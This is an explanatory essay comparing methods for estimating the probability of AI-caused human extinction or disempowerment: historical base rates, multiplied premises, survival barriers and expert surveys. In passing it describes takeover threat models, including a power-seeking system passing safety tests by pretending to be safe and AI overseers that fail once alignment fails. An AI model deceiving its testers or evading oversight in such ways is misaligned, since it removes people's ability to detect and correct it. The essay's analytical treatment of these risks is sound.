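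The prehistoric extinctions took thousands of years, so Freitas-Groff also had to decide how many of them to count for a fifty-year period. He allowed for two possibilities, which fossil evidence can't decide between. AI might act no faster than a biological species, and so cause almost no extinctions in that time. Or its effects might depend on how much computing it does, in which case it could go through the equivalent of human prehistory in a few decades.

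### Asteroids, faulty cars and chatbots

Comparing AI with other proposed causes of extinction gives a much lower figure. Freitas-Groff collected estimates for asteroids, exploding stars, nuclear war, climate change, nanotechnology and other dangers. The highest was for bioterrorism. Extrapolating from past attacks gives about a 1 in 90,000 chance per year of an attack that kills eight billion people, or 0.056% over fifty years. That is ten times the average for these proposed causes.

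All of these figures come from models, and some are extremely low. The estimated chance that the vacuum of space will collapse is at most 1 in 10⁶⁶⁰ a year, far lower than the chance of a mistake in any argument for that estimate.

Freitas-Groff thinks this comparison probably understates the risk from AI, because an AI pursuing a goal might look for survivors and an asteroid doesn't. He also thinks it could overstate the risk, because scientists have established how an asteroid could kill everyone, while the case that AI could do so rests mostly on argument.

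The estimate also depends on whether it assumes the dangerous event has already begun. Most years have no giant asteroid impact or biological warfare, which keeps the yearly risk from those dangers low. When Freitas-Groff calculated the chance of extinction per event, the average rose to 0.12%, more than twenty times the fifty-year figure. The higher figure better suits someone who thinks superhuman AI is certain to arrive and will be most dangerous when it does.

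He is less confident in the other two comparisons. For AI incidents, he used a public database of AI failures, at most a few dozen of which involved deaths. He fitted several curves to the death tolls and extended them to eight billion deaths. A bell curve gave a chance of practically zero, while a heavy-tailed curve gave up to about 1 in 10,000 a year. No statistical test supported any of the fits. His estimates also rose tenfold to a hundredfold when he treated every AI company, patent or publication as a separate source of risk.

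The highest rate for product defects is for cars, with 58.5% of models recalled at some point within fifty years. The lowest is for meat, where the chance that a piece kills someone because of a fault is about 1 in 5 billion. Drug regulators withdrew 1.35% of new drugs for safety reasons. These rates depend on how strict the rules are as well as how dangerous the products are, because countries where people care more about safety recall more cars. A faulty brake also kills a few people at most, so even the rate of deadly defects is weak evidence about the chance of extinction.

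### Which inventions looked threatening

The comparison with inventions is the most natural, since AI is an invention, and it is simple enough to work through. Suppose people have made n inventions that seemed capable of causing extinction, and none has. Freitas-Groff used the Jeffreys formula, the one that gave a 0.6% yearly chance of nuclear war, with inventions in place of years:

chance that the next one causes extinction = 1 / (2 + 2n)

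With n = 7, this is 1/16, or 6.25%. With n = 81, it is 1/164, or 0.61%. Both counts come from lists he made using Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions. For one, he included every invention for which he could think of a story ending in something like extinction. For the other, he estimated how many past inventions would have seemed as threatening in their day as the most worrying new technologies do now. He also grouped the inventions into about nine categories, which gives 5%.

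| Inventions without an extinction | Jeffreys | Laplace | A prior worth 1,000 inventions with one extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6.25% | 11.1% | 0.10% |
| 9 | 5.0% | 9.1% | 0.10% |
| 81 | 0.61% | 1.2% | 0.09% |

Going from the longest list to the shortest multiplies the Jeffreys estimate by ten, while changing the prior can multiply an estimate by sixty. The strong prior in the last column gives about 0.1% whichever list is used, because it carries as much weight as a thousand safe inventions, and adding a few dozen more barely changes the result.

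A person who finds every new machine alarming will list many threats that came to nothing, and so can get a lower estimate for AI than a person who is hard to frighten and lists only a few, such as nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. Those few are also unfinished cases. Nuclear weapons haven't caused extinction yet, but they still exist, so it is too early to count them as a safe result.

Freitas-Groff treats the result as an upper limit, because the Jeffreys prior leaves out everything else people know about how hard it is to wipe out humanity. He also calculated how high the risk per invention could be before humanity's survival became very surprising. If each of the 81 inventions had carried a risk above 5.5%, humanity would have had less than a 1% chance of surviving them all. The short list of seven inventions rules out very little, because the same limit is about 48%.

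### From 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6

Freitas-Groff combines the comparisons in different ways, and his estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. His averages range from 0.03% to 4%, almost entirely because some are ordinary means and others are geometric means, which limit the effect of the highest figures.

The ordinary mean is better for someone who thinks one of the comparisons is right but doesn't know which. If there is a 50% chance that the true risk is 10% and a 50% chance that it is 0.001%, the overall risk is about 5%. The geometric mean makes more sense when the figures are noisy measurements of the same quantity, which these comparisons are not.

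Freitas-Groff's ordinary mean for the first ten years after superhuman AI arrives is about 1%, a tenth of Hubinger's lower bound. The actual gap is wider, because Hubinger's decade began in September 2026 and includes the time before superhuman AI arrives. Someone who starts from these comparisons needs evidence about AI itself that multiplies the odds at least elevenfold to reach "more than 10%".

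Freitas-Groff was surprised by how much higher the figures were for control than for extinction. He estimated that superhuman AI would come to control 5% to 60% of the resources now available to people, with averages of 16% to 26%. His fifty-year estimate was 31% based on forecasts of automation, 20% based on governments and corporations, 14% based on inventions that transformed the world, and 6% based on more capable species.

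These figures measure different things, since the one for inventions is a chance that the world changes, while the others are shares of land, money or work. Control can also be harmless. US government spending equals about 44% of the economy, but much of it goes back to people as pensions, schools and roads. Freitas-Groff suggests that the risk of existential catastrophe, which includes a permanent loss of control, lies between his range for extinction and his range for control. People who include loss of control in P(doom) can therefore use the same history to justify a higher number than people who mean only extinction.

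### The outside view

Forecasters use the term "outside view" for a forecast that starts from past cases and "inside view" for one that starts from the details of the present case. The best-known argument for the outside view comes from a 1993 paper by Daniel Kahneman and the business scholar Dan Lovallo. Kahneman had once joined a team writing a school course, and its members expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. One of them recalled that about 40% of similar teams had never finished and that the others had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team took eight years. Kahneman and Lovallo concluded that, when both views are used with equal skill, the outside view is "much more likely to yield a realistic estimate."

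Philip Tetlock, who led the research on superforecasters, and the journalist Dan Gardner reported in their 2015 book *Superforecasting* that the best forecasters usually begin with a base rate and then adjust it. A forecaster who stops at the base rate leaves out whatever makes the case different.

Yudkowsky accepts the outside view (predicting from similar past cases) for problems like homework. *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010) describes Japanese students who expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline. They finished one day before it, which is also when they said they had finished similar work in the past. Past essays help predict the next one because they are the same kind of task. Yudkowsky doubts that AI capable of improving itself belongs to any class of cases people have already observed.

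He mainly objects to using the outside view to end a discussion. If someone explains why AI differs from earlier technologies, an opponent can reply that people always think their own case is special and that experiments show they are wrong. But those experiments, which were about essays and Christmas shopping, don't show that someone who has picked a few loosely similar historical events should ignore everything known about how AI works. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (2005), Yudkowsky had earlier reserved the term "outside view" for cases where someone can look up what happened "the last dozen times someone tried pretty much the same thing."

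The economist Robin Hanson, one of the people Yudkowsky was criticizing, replied that he had never tried to end the discussion and had argued about the details at length. Hanson thinks the two views differ only in degree. He argues that every forecast relies on general categories, and that forecasters should ask how well each category has worked before. Historians can date and measure "farming" and "industry", while "intelligence" and "self-improvement", which Yudkowsky relied on, had a much shorter record. Asking for a track record is reasonable, but a category can be easy to measure and still be irrelevant to what makes AI dangerous.

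A forecaster can build a good record by ignoring rare dangers. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, points out that until a catastrophe with a 2% yearly chance happens, forecasters who say 0% look better than those who correctly say 2%. Similarly, surviving past inventions doesn't prove that they carried no risk. If each of 81 threatening inventions had carried a 1% risk of extinction, humanity would still have had a 44% chance of surviving them all.

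### Reference-class tennis

Yudkowsky called it "reference class tennis" when each side of an argument answers the other's set of past cases with a different set that suits its own conclusion. His essay describes three such sets.

| Who proposed it | What advanced AI resembles | What to expect |
|---|---|---|
| taw, a writer on the forum LessWrong | Past beliefs that a new world was coming | Nothing, since such beliefs have always failed |
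| Hanson | The arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry | An economy that doubles every week or two |
| Yudkowsky | The origin of life and the start of human design | Changes so large that cautious forecasts look foolish |

Each comparison has something in its favor, and each was chosen by someone who already expected the result it gives. Yudkowsky points out that whatever happens, people will be able to say afterward which set AI belonged to, but this doesn't help anyone choose beforehand. He would rather reason about causes and accept vague predictions. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* also rejects these comparisons, arguing that we can't learn from any of them whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

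Freitas-Groff agrees that there are many possible comparisons to choose from, but he doesn't think this rules out using them. Some comparisons are more plausible than others, the spread of results shows which estimates are reasonable, and the exercise shows what someone has to believe to reach a given number. In his results, only the extinction of megafauna gives a figure near or above 50%, so anyone who uses history to argue that human extinction is more likely than not is relying on that case. He recommends starting from these figures and then adjusting them for other arguments, which answers Yudkowsky's complaint that people use such comparisons to end the discussion.

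His reply works better against extreme estimates than against moderate ones. Suppose a skeptic is 90% sure that AI belongs with asteroids and other known threats, and divides the remaining 10% equally between the species and invention comparisons. Using Freitas-Groff's means, the risk over fifty years is:

0.90 × 0.005% + 0.05 × 6.69% + 0.05 × 3.94% = 0.54%

That is about a hundred times the 0.005% for known threats alone, so even a small doubt about which comparison is right rules out a very low estimate. The highest estimate that any weighting of his five means can give is 6.69%. To reach 10% over fifty years, someone who would otherwise say 3% would have to believe there is about a 15% chance that AI will do to humanity what humans did to the megafauna. We can't tell from history whether that 15% is too high, but it is a more specific claim for the two sides to argue about than the 10%.

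### Shared causes of catastrophe

Steinhardt's method makes it harder to choose a convenient comparison. He looked for properties that past causes of mass death and extinction had in common, and checked whether AI has them. Some causes, such as changes in climate, were already large when they began. Others were organisms that copied themselves and were well adapted to spreading, such as new diseases and invasive species. The rest were mostly groups of people who coordinated to get land, resources or power. He reasons that something can do global harm only if it starts out large or has a way of growing.

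Most technologies have neither property. A steam engine, for example, can't build another steam engine. Steinhardt notes that no past technology has directly caused a catastrophe as large as those he considers, so he thinks that being a new technology shouldn't by itself put AI far above the base rate. But AI can copy itself, adapt quickly to new data through training, and perhaps learn to coordinate in much larger groups than people can. It could also cause political unrest by putting people out of work. On the other side, he notes that AI could help with famine and climate change, though many harmless technologies offer similar benefits.

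The same history shows why most threats to a species don't drive it extinct. Prey evolve defenses, and predators starve when prey become scarce. A disease that kills too many of its hosts stops spreading. Steinhardt concludes that a newcomer usually causes extinction only if its victims aren't adapted to it and it doesn't depend on them for its own survival. AI still needs people to make its chips, run its power plants and repair its data centers, so an AI that killed everyone today would soon stop working. This protection will weaken if robots take over those jobs.

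Steinhardt estimated from the historical record that there was about a 5% chance of some event killing at least a tenth of humanity within 25 years, and he expected AI to add another 10 percentage points. Spread evenly, the added risk is about 4% a decade. That is less than half of Hubinger's lower bound, and it includes catastrophes that most of humanity could survive.

The properties make AI a more plausible danger than a steam engine, but they don't establish the figure of 10, because someone could accept all of them and add 2 points or 40 instead. Steinhardt wrote that he would justify the number in his next post, and his *Forecasting AI Overview* (2023) announced one called "Forecasting Catastrophic Risks from AI." That post doesn't appear among those listed under his LessWrong username, jsteinhardt, up to March 2025.

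Steinhardt came closest to calculating the 10 points in an essay written a few weeks earlier, *GPT-2030 and Catastrophic Drives* (2023), which describes four ways a future AI could cause a catastrophe. For each, he gave a 3% to 20% chance that something like it is possible. He added that this isn't the chance that it happens, because an AI would also have to try it and succeed. If the four are independent, the chance that at least one is possible is between 11% and 59%. To reach 10% from these four alone, the chance that an AI tries a possible route and succeeds would have to be between 17% and 87%. The essay doesn't estimate that chance, and it also counts outcomes that might kill few people, such as the permanent loss of digital infrastructure. Steinhardt therefore looked at base rates but chose the 10 points by judgment.

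### AI since 2023

Both sets of estimates date from 2023, and later progress in AI affects some of the comparisons more than others. A few more years without extinction hardly change the comparison with past inventions. Counting today's AI as one more harmless invention lowers the 6.25% estimate to 5.6% and leaves the 0.61% estimate almost unchanged. Even that small reduction is doubtful, because the AI that people fear hasn't been built yet.

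The danger from known threats such as asteroids hasn't changed, but AI now resembles them less. Freitas-Groff thought the comparison gave too low a figure because AI might pursue goals, and companies now sell AI agents that do so for long periods. The 0.005% figure is therefore harder to defend as a starting point for AI. The record of AI incidents has also grown, but we can't tell from more data on present systems how a far more capable one would behave.

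Faster AI progress affects the species comparison more than the others. Freitas-Groff put the risk at 1.6% for the first ten years after superhuman AI arrives, because he thought AI would probably need longer than that to do as much computing as humanity had done in its history. If AI did as much in ten years as he allowed for in fifty, the ten-year estimate would rise to his fifty-year figure of 6.7%. His figures for AI's share of the economy also need revising, since they rely on automation forecasts from 2017 and early 2023.

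Forecasters have underestimated the pace of AI before. In a competition that Steinhardt helped commission, they predicted scores on four AI tests, and progress generally beat their forecasts in the first year. The original forecasters were too low again in the second year, although the forecasting site Metaculus did better. Sempere suggests that people with good forecasting records may have adapted to a period when technology changed slowly. These forecasts were about AI's abilities rather than its danger, but a more capable AI fits the species comparison better, which has the highest figures.

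Two of Steinhardt's three properties are also easier to see now than in 2023. Companies routinely have many copies of a model divide the work on one task. Adaptation is less advanced, because most models still learn lasting new skills only when a company retrains them. An AI that could keep learning on its own while spreading from computer to computer would be much more like the diseases and invasive species in Steinhardt's record.

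## Multiplying the steps of an argument about AI catastrophe

Steinhardt estimated the chance that each of four routes to catastrophe was possible, but not the chance that an AI would try one and succeed. Other forecasters have put a number on every step and multiplied them, which avoids having to choose past cases. If A, B and C must all happen for a catastrophe to occur, its probability is:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B)

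Each probability after the first is the chance of an event given that the earlier ones have happened. The multiplication rule is always true, so mistakes come from the list of events or from the probabilities assigned to them.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known calculation of this kind is in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He considers AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could gain from power over people, and outperform the best humans at work that brings power, such as research or persuasion. He estimates the chance that people permanently lose control to such systems by 2070, a broader outcome than the extinction in Hubinger's estimate.

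| Premise | Chance, if the earlier ones hold | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
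| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gave the third premise only 40%, partly because he expected ordinary testing to reveal many dangerous systems before anyone used them. A system could pass by pretending to be safe, but only if it cared about being released and avoided detection. He was cautious about the fifth premise because a trillion dollars of damage is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and far less severe than people losing control of the world.

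In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%. The note doesn't include new figures for the premises, but fairly small increases would be enough to raise the total that much. Six premises at 61% each give about 5%, and at 68% each they give 10%. When he tried low and high figures for his premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

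New developments in AI can also settle whether a premise is true. Progress since 2021 has made the first two premises much more likely, and someone who now treats both as certain gets 9.9% by multiplying Carlsmith's other four probabilities.

Carlsmith calls his product a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen without all six premises. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without a strong incentive. He would add one or two percentage points for such cases, but he leaves out disasters that don't involve power-seeking AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) divides the total risk into permanent losses that follow a specified catastrophe and those that happen without one, such as people gradually giving up control. If 2% of the futures in which Carlsmith's six premises don't all hold end in such a loss, his 5.1% becomes 7.0%.

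### Four stages or eight

A long list of stages can make almost anything look unlikely. *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (2016) recounts how Nate Silver, in 2015, named six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave him a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. Trump won. One surprise doesn't prove that 2% was wrong, but Silver's method would have given Trump a 25% chance once he had passed four stages. At that point, prediction markets put his chance at 74%.

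Yudkowsky says Silver should have asked how likely Trump was to pass each stage after passing all the earlier ones. Suppose a candidate is equally likely to be strong, with a 90% chance of passing any stage, or weak, with a 10% chance. Before the race, the candidate has a 50% chance of passing each stage. But a candidate who passes several is almost certainly strong, and so has about a 90% chance of passing the next. The chance of passing all six is 0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.1⁶, or 27%, about seventeen times the result of multiplying six 50% chances together.

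Yudkowsky named this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. *Multiple Stage Fallacy* describes how someone can make even things that happened look improbable by listing stages, giving each a probability and multiplying them. Carlsmith warned that people may find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have come true when judging a later one. He also warned that they may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so each added premise lowers the result.

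Suppose someone thinks an AI catastrophe takes four steps: a company builds a dangerous system, the company releases it, the system tries to take control, and nobody stops it. If each step has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of catastrophe is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. Another person splits every step in two, so "the company releases it" becomes "safety tests miss the danger" and "managers approve the release".

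| Stages | Chance of each | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Four | 50% | 6.25% |
| Eight | 50% | 0.39% |
| Eight | 70.7% | 6.25% |

If someone splits each stage of a four-stage argument in two and still gives every stage 50%, the total is one-sixteenth as high for the same events. To keep the total unchanged, the two halves of each 50% stage have to multiply to 50%, which takes about 70.7% each. With 32 stages, each would need almost 92%, and few people would write down 32 numbers that high about the future of AI.

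Using fewer stages is also risky, because a short argument can hide steps that might fail. Carlsmith tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which gives 4.6%. This is close to his 5% estimate but supports it only weakly, since he was used to thinking in six premises and was trying to keep his numbers consistent.

*Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks down arguments about AI from Lex Fridman's podcast and reports that speakers left at least one premise unstated for 76% of their conclusions. Pessimistic conclusions had an average of 5.85 premises, more than optimistic or neutral ones. If each of six premises has an 80% chance of being true given that the earlier ones are true, the chance that all six are true is 26%. But the number of premises doesn't show which side is right, because a speaker who argues carefully may state more of them.

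### Four ways to survive

Carlsmith's method starts from safety and asks what would have to go wrong. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from danger and ask what would have to go right. They name four barriers, any one of which would save humanity:

- Technical plateau: scientists never work out how to build extremely powerful AI.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans research into it.
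- Alignment: extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals don't lead it to destroy humanity.
- Oversight: people reliably detect and disable any AI that has such a goal.

The three philosophers see problems with each barrier. Investment and rapid progress are evidence against a technical plateau. A ban would need the agreement of countries that gain by breaking it. Powerful AI might compete with people for resources, which makes alignment harder. Oversight has to keep working for as long as dangerous systems exist.

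Humanity is destroyed only if every barrier fails, so the chance of destruction is found by multiplying together each barrier's chance of failing, given that the earlier ones have failed. Cappelen and colleagues calculate this for several imaginary people. The middle columns give the chance that each barrier succeeds.

| View | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity is destroyed |
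|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist thinks each barrier is nine times as likely to fail as the strong optimist does. Over four barriers, that makes the pessimist's estimate 9⁴, or 6,561, times as high.

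These figures aren't directly comparable with Hubinger's because they cover a few thousand years and count a drastic fall in population or a loss of human autonomy as destruction. The length of the period matters most for oversight. If oversight has a 0.1% chance of failing each year, it has a 99% chance of lasting a decade but only a 14% chance of lasting 2,000 years.

Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is at least about 5%. They argue that if the two plateaus together have at most an 80% chance of saving humanity, a risk below 5% requires alignment and oversight together to have more than a 75% chance, which they consider quite a strong view. But if alignment and oversight have a 50% chance each, their combined chance is already 75%. Someone who accepts the 80% and is only slightly more hopeful than the moderate optimist about alignment and oversight could reasonably put the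 risk below 5%.

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that a 50% chance of successful oversight may be too high. The best way to oversee powerful AI may be to use other AI, which works only if that AI is aligned. Such methods are useless once alignment has failed, so if they make up half of the possible methods, the chance that oversight succeeds falls from 50% to 25%. The moderate optimist's risk then rises from 6.25% to 9.4%. Grossi also counts a research ban as a crude form of oversight, which would have failed by this point too. Giving equal weight to bans, methods that depend on alignment, and all other methods raises the risk to 10.4%.

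The same reasoning can also lower the estimate. Grossi adds a fifth barrier for survival stories that nobody has thought of. If this barrier has a 50% chance of preventing catastrophe, it halves the original 6.25% risk to 3.1%. If it contains four separate stories, each with a 50% chance, the risk falls to 0.39%, the same drop as from splitting four stages into eight. Since nobody knows how many such stories there are, Grossi doubts that anyone can put a definite number, or even a range, on the risk.

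He also objects that the model is linear, meaning it treats the barriers as separate defenses, even though trying to use one may weaken another. If governments try to ban AI research and fail, safety researchers may have lost years of funding by the time powerful AI arrives. The multiplication rule can allow for this, because the chance that oversight works without a successful ban can be an average of the case where nobody tried a ban and the case where people tried and fell behind. But few people who write down 50% have worked out that average, and someone deciding whether to support a ban needs a separate estimate for each case.

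Leonard Dung suggests combining the two approaches in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe* (2025). The estimated risk is too low when it comes from a list of steps to disaster, because the list misses some disasters, and too high when it comes from a list of barriers, which misses some ways to survive. Dung gives the example of a world where many powerful AI systems keep one another in check, even though some are hostile to people.

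Cappelen and colleagues are willing to add this as a fifth story and agree that, in principle, their method gives an upper limit. They doubt that the overestimate is large, because their list probably covers most of the ways to survive, just as illness, a better party and a canceled babysitter probably cover most of the reasons a guest might not come. But we know those reasons from experience with many parties, and nobody has seen a civilization survive superintelligent AI. The totals are also upper limits only if the numbers for each step are right. An estimate that leaves out a survival story can still be too low if it sets the chance of successful alignment too high.

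### Ten weak reasons for safety

In *AI Doomerism as Science Fiction*, the writer Richard Hanania argues for optimism by imagining ten arguments against AI doom, each with only a 20% chance of being right. Humanity is safe if any one of them is right, and the chance that all ten are wrong is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Many weak arguments can therefore together make a strong case for skepticism.

Hanania then lists eight reasons AI might not cause a catastrophe, with probabilities that he says he made up. They include a 35% chance that AI research stalls indefinitely, a 30% chance that alignment is fairly easy and a 10% chance that AI is simply benevolent. Multiplying the chances that each reason fails gives a 12% risk of catastrophe. He admits that two pairs of reasons overlap. AI that doesn't seek power unless someone programs it to is one way for alignment to be easy, and two other reasons both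 depend on greater intelligence mattering less than people think. Counting only the more likely reason in each pair raises the risk from 12% to 22%.

Reasons can also be separate and still depend on the same unknown fact. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI systems easily learn human values. If they do, each of the ten reasons has a 40% chance of being right, and if they don't, none of them is. Each reason still has a 20% chance overall, but the chance that all ten fail is:

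0.5 × 0.6¹⁰ + 0.5 × 1 = 50.3%

If the ten reasons are all right or all wrong together, the figure is 80%. Real reasons for optimism probably fall between this case and full independence. A stall in research has little to do with whether AI would be benevolent, but several of Hanania's other reasons depend on what goals AI systems turn out to have.

Hanania expects that listing every way of solving alignment would make the case for doom look even weaker. That would happen only if he gave each new way too high a chance. If alignment has a 30% chance of being easy, the chances of ten ways for it to be easy must still add up to 30%, after allowing for overlaps.

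Pessimists can make the same mistake in reverse. One reader objected that Hanania's method could equally be used to argue that humanity is doomed, because AI could kill everyone in any of several ways. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out that if someone slightly overestimates the probability of each of many routes, the total can be far too high. Twenty separate routes at 0.5% each add up to 10%, but if the right figure for each is 0.1%, the total is 2%. Few people can tell 0.5% from 0.1% by intuition. The essay adds that people rarely write such sums down, and often just say that there are many routes to disaster.

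### Which average to use

Carlsmith multiplied single estimates for his six premises, although he was unsure of all of them. Bates, in *Dissolving AI Risk*, included that uncertainty in the calculation. Bates asked 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as experts, to estimate each step of an argument like Carlsmith's. Ordinary summaries of their answers put the total risk between 10% and 50%.

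Bates then drew an answer for each step at random, multiplied the answers together, and repeated this many times to get a range of possible risks. One very low answer makes the whole product low, so more than half of the results were below 3%. The best estimate in *Dissolving AI Risk*, about 1.6%, is a geometric mean of odds rather than probabilities. Bates agreed in the comments that the main text should have made this clearer.

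An example with two possible worlds shows the difference between means. Suppose AI is equally likely to be hard to control, with a 20% risk of catastrophe, or easy to control, with a 0.1% risk. Among 1,000 planets in our position, 500 would have AI that is hard to control, and about 100 of those would have a catastrophe. The other 500 would have an average of half a catastrophe in total. That makes 100.5 catastrophes per 1,000 planets, or about 10%, which is the arithmetic mean of 20% and 0.1%.

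Dividing each risk by the chance of safety gives odds of 0.25 and 0.001. The geometric mean of these odds is the square root of their product, 0.0158, which is a probability of about 1.6%. Someone who relied on it would expect 16 catastrophes on the 1,000 planets, when the true average is about 100.

If the risk in the easy world were one in a billion, the expected number of catastrophes would fall only from 100.5 to 100, but the geometric mean would fall a thousandfold, to about 0.0016%. The geometric mean is very sensitive to how safe the easy world is, even though that makes almost no difference to the overall risk.

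As with Freitas-Groff's comparisons, the right mean depends on what the figures represent. The 42 answers are partly rough guesses at the same number, which suits a geometric mean, but Bates describes the results as different worlds we may be living in, which calls for the arithmetic mean. Drawing each step separately can also make the average too low, because people who are pessimistic about one step are often pessimistic about others, and separate draws remove that correlation.

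The essay is still right that we may be more likely than not to live in a low-risk world even if the overall risk is 10%. Bates therefore wants researchers to work out which kind of world we live in. Survey respondents disagreed most about whether people could stop a misaligned AI that had already gained substantial resources. The self-described experts put the chance that people couldn't at about three in four, while the others put it at roughly one in two.

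### From 2.76% to 17.42%

The blogger Liam Robins has published every step of his estimate more than once, so readers can see why it changed. *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why* (Robins, 2025) starts from eleven claims collected by Liron Shapira, who hosts debates about AI risk and puts the chance of doom at roughly 50%. Shapira thinks anyone who doesn't expect doom must accept at least one of these claims.

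Robins gave a 15% chance that AI better than humans at all significant mental work won't arrive by 2040, a 30% chance that intelligence leads to moral goodness, and a 50% chance that the most powerful AI won't try to conquer the universe. He treated one claim as a repeat and another as irrelevant, which left nine probabilities. Eight of these are barriers, and the chance that they all fail is 18%. His flowchart gave a higher figure, 30.63%, because it also allowed for a bad outcome after people have solved alignment.

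Robins thought this was too high, so he adjusted it for three pieces of outside evidence. He multiplied it by 0.75 because past predictions of doom had failed, by 0.2 because superforecasters gave much lower figures, and by 0.6 because AI developers and governments didn't seem worried. Together these factors multiply the estimate by 0.09, which gives 2.76%.

Robins called the three numbers Bayes factors. A Bayes factor measures how much more or less likely the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. It should multiply the odds, but Robins multiplied the probability. A probability of 30.63% is odds of 0.44 to 1, and multiplying those odds by 0.09 gives a probability of 3.8%. A reader noticed that Robins's method could never give more than 9%, even if the eleven claims had made doom certain.

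Robins updated the post eleven days later. His estimate rose from about 3% to 8% during a debate recorded in *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End* (Shapira). A year later, he published *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (Robins, 2026).

| Date | From the claims about AI | Outside adjustment | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 12, 2025 | 30.63% | Multiply by 0.09 | 2.76% |
| June 23, 2025 | 37.5% | Multiply by 0.09 | 3.38% |
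| August 6, 2026 | 42.22% | 60% weight on superforecasters' 0.88% | 17.42% |

His views on AI itself changed modestly between the last two versions. He had become surer that very capable AI would arrive by 2040 and less sure that intelligence brings moral goodness. But he also thought people were more likely to catch and stop a dangerous AI (30%, up from 20%), because companies and governments had reacted to recent incidents. If he had kept the old adjustment, these changes would have raised his estimate only from 3.38% to 3.80%.

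Nearly all of the increase came from the new adjustment. Robins decided that most past prophets of doom were a poor comparison for leading AI scientists, and that it had been naive to treat the silence of developers and officials as a sign of safety. He also stopped multiplying by a factor for the superforecasters and instead averaged their 0.88% with his own figure:

0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.42%

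Robins calls the 60% weight largely arbitrary. The same calculation gives 9.1% with a weight of 80% on the superforecasters, and 25.7% with a weight of 40%. Someone who agrees with all his answers about AI could get a result above or below Hubinger's 10%, depending on how much they trust the superforecasters.

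## How far to trust published forecasts of AI catastrophe

Robins's estimate depends heavily on how far he trusts the superforecasters. They are one of several groups that researchers have questioned about AI since 2022, and the groups' median answers range from 0.38% to 25%. Some of that gap comes from disagreement about AI, but much of it comes from asking different people about different outcomes.

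| Who answered | When | Outcome | By | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | June to October 2022 | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same tournament | June to October 2022 | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| 1,321 AI researchers | October 2023 | AI causes human extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | No date | 5% |
| 59 AI safety leaders | February 2026 | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2100 | 25% |
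| Panel of AI experts | May to June 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 5% |
| Four AI models | September 2026 | AI kills at least 10% of people | 2100 | 12.3% |

The 2022 figures come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its participants included 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI and other threats, according to Hadshar, who wrote about it with the Forecasting Research Institute. The researchers' answers come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a survey of 2,778 people by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. About half of them saw this wording of the question. The safety leaders were attending a conference for people who work on existential risk.

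The 2026 panel is a newer project of the Forecasting Research Institute. Its 339 experts from industry, academia and policy answer a new set of questions every month (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*).

Only the tournament figures are about extinction alone. The panel's question covers catastrophes that most of humanity could survive, but not a loss of control in which nobody dies. The questions put to the researchers and the safety leaders include that outcome. The safety leaders' question didn't mention AI, so their 25% also includes nuclear war and engineered diseases. One safety leader put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment.

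None of these figures covers the same decade as Hubinger's "more than 10%". The panel's forecasts come closest, with medians of 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. A straight line between them gives about 0.8% by September 2036. Hubinger's lower bound is more than twelve times as high, and it refers to a much worse outcome than the panel's.

### Who answers

The 59 safety leaders may give high figures because they know more than other people, or because people who think AI is unlikely to be dangerous seldom choose to work on AI safety. We can't tell from their answers which explanation is right. They also disagreed widely. Half of them gave figures between 14% and 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%.

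An audience can select itself in the same way. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, polled people at a Harvard talk about Soares's book. Among the 89 who completed both polls, the median answer was already in the 40–60% range before the talk and rose to the 60–80% range an hour later. Of the 15 who knew a little about the subject beforehand, nine gave a higher range afterward and none a lower one. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two gave a lower range and none a higher one. Respondents also had to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, which probably pushed their answers up.

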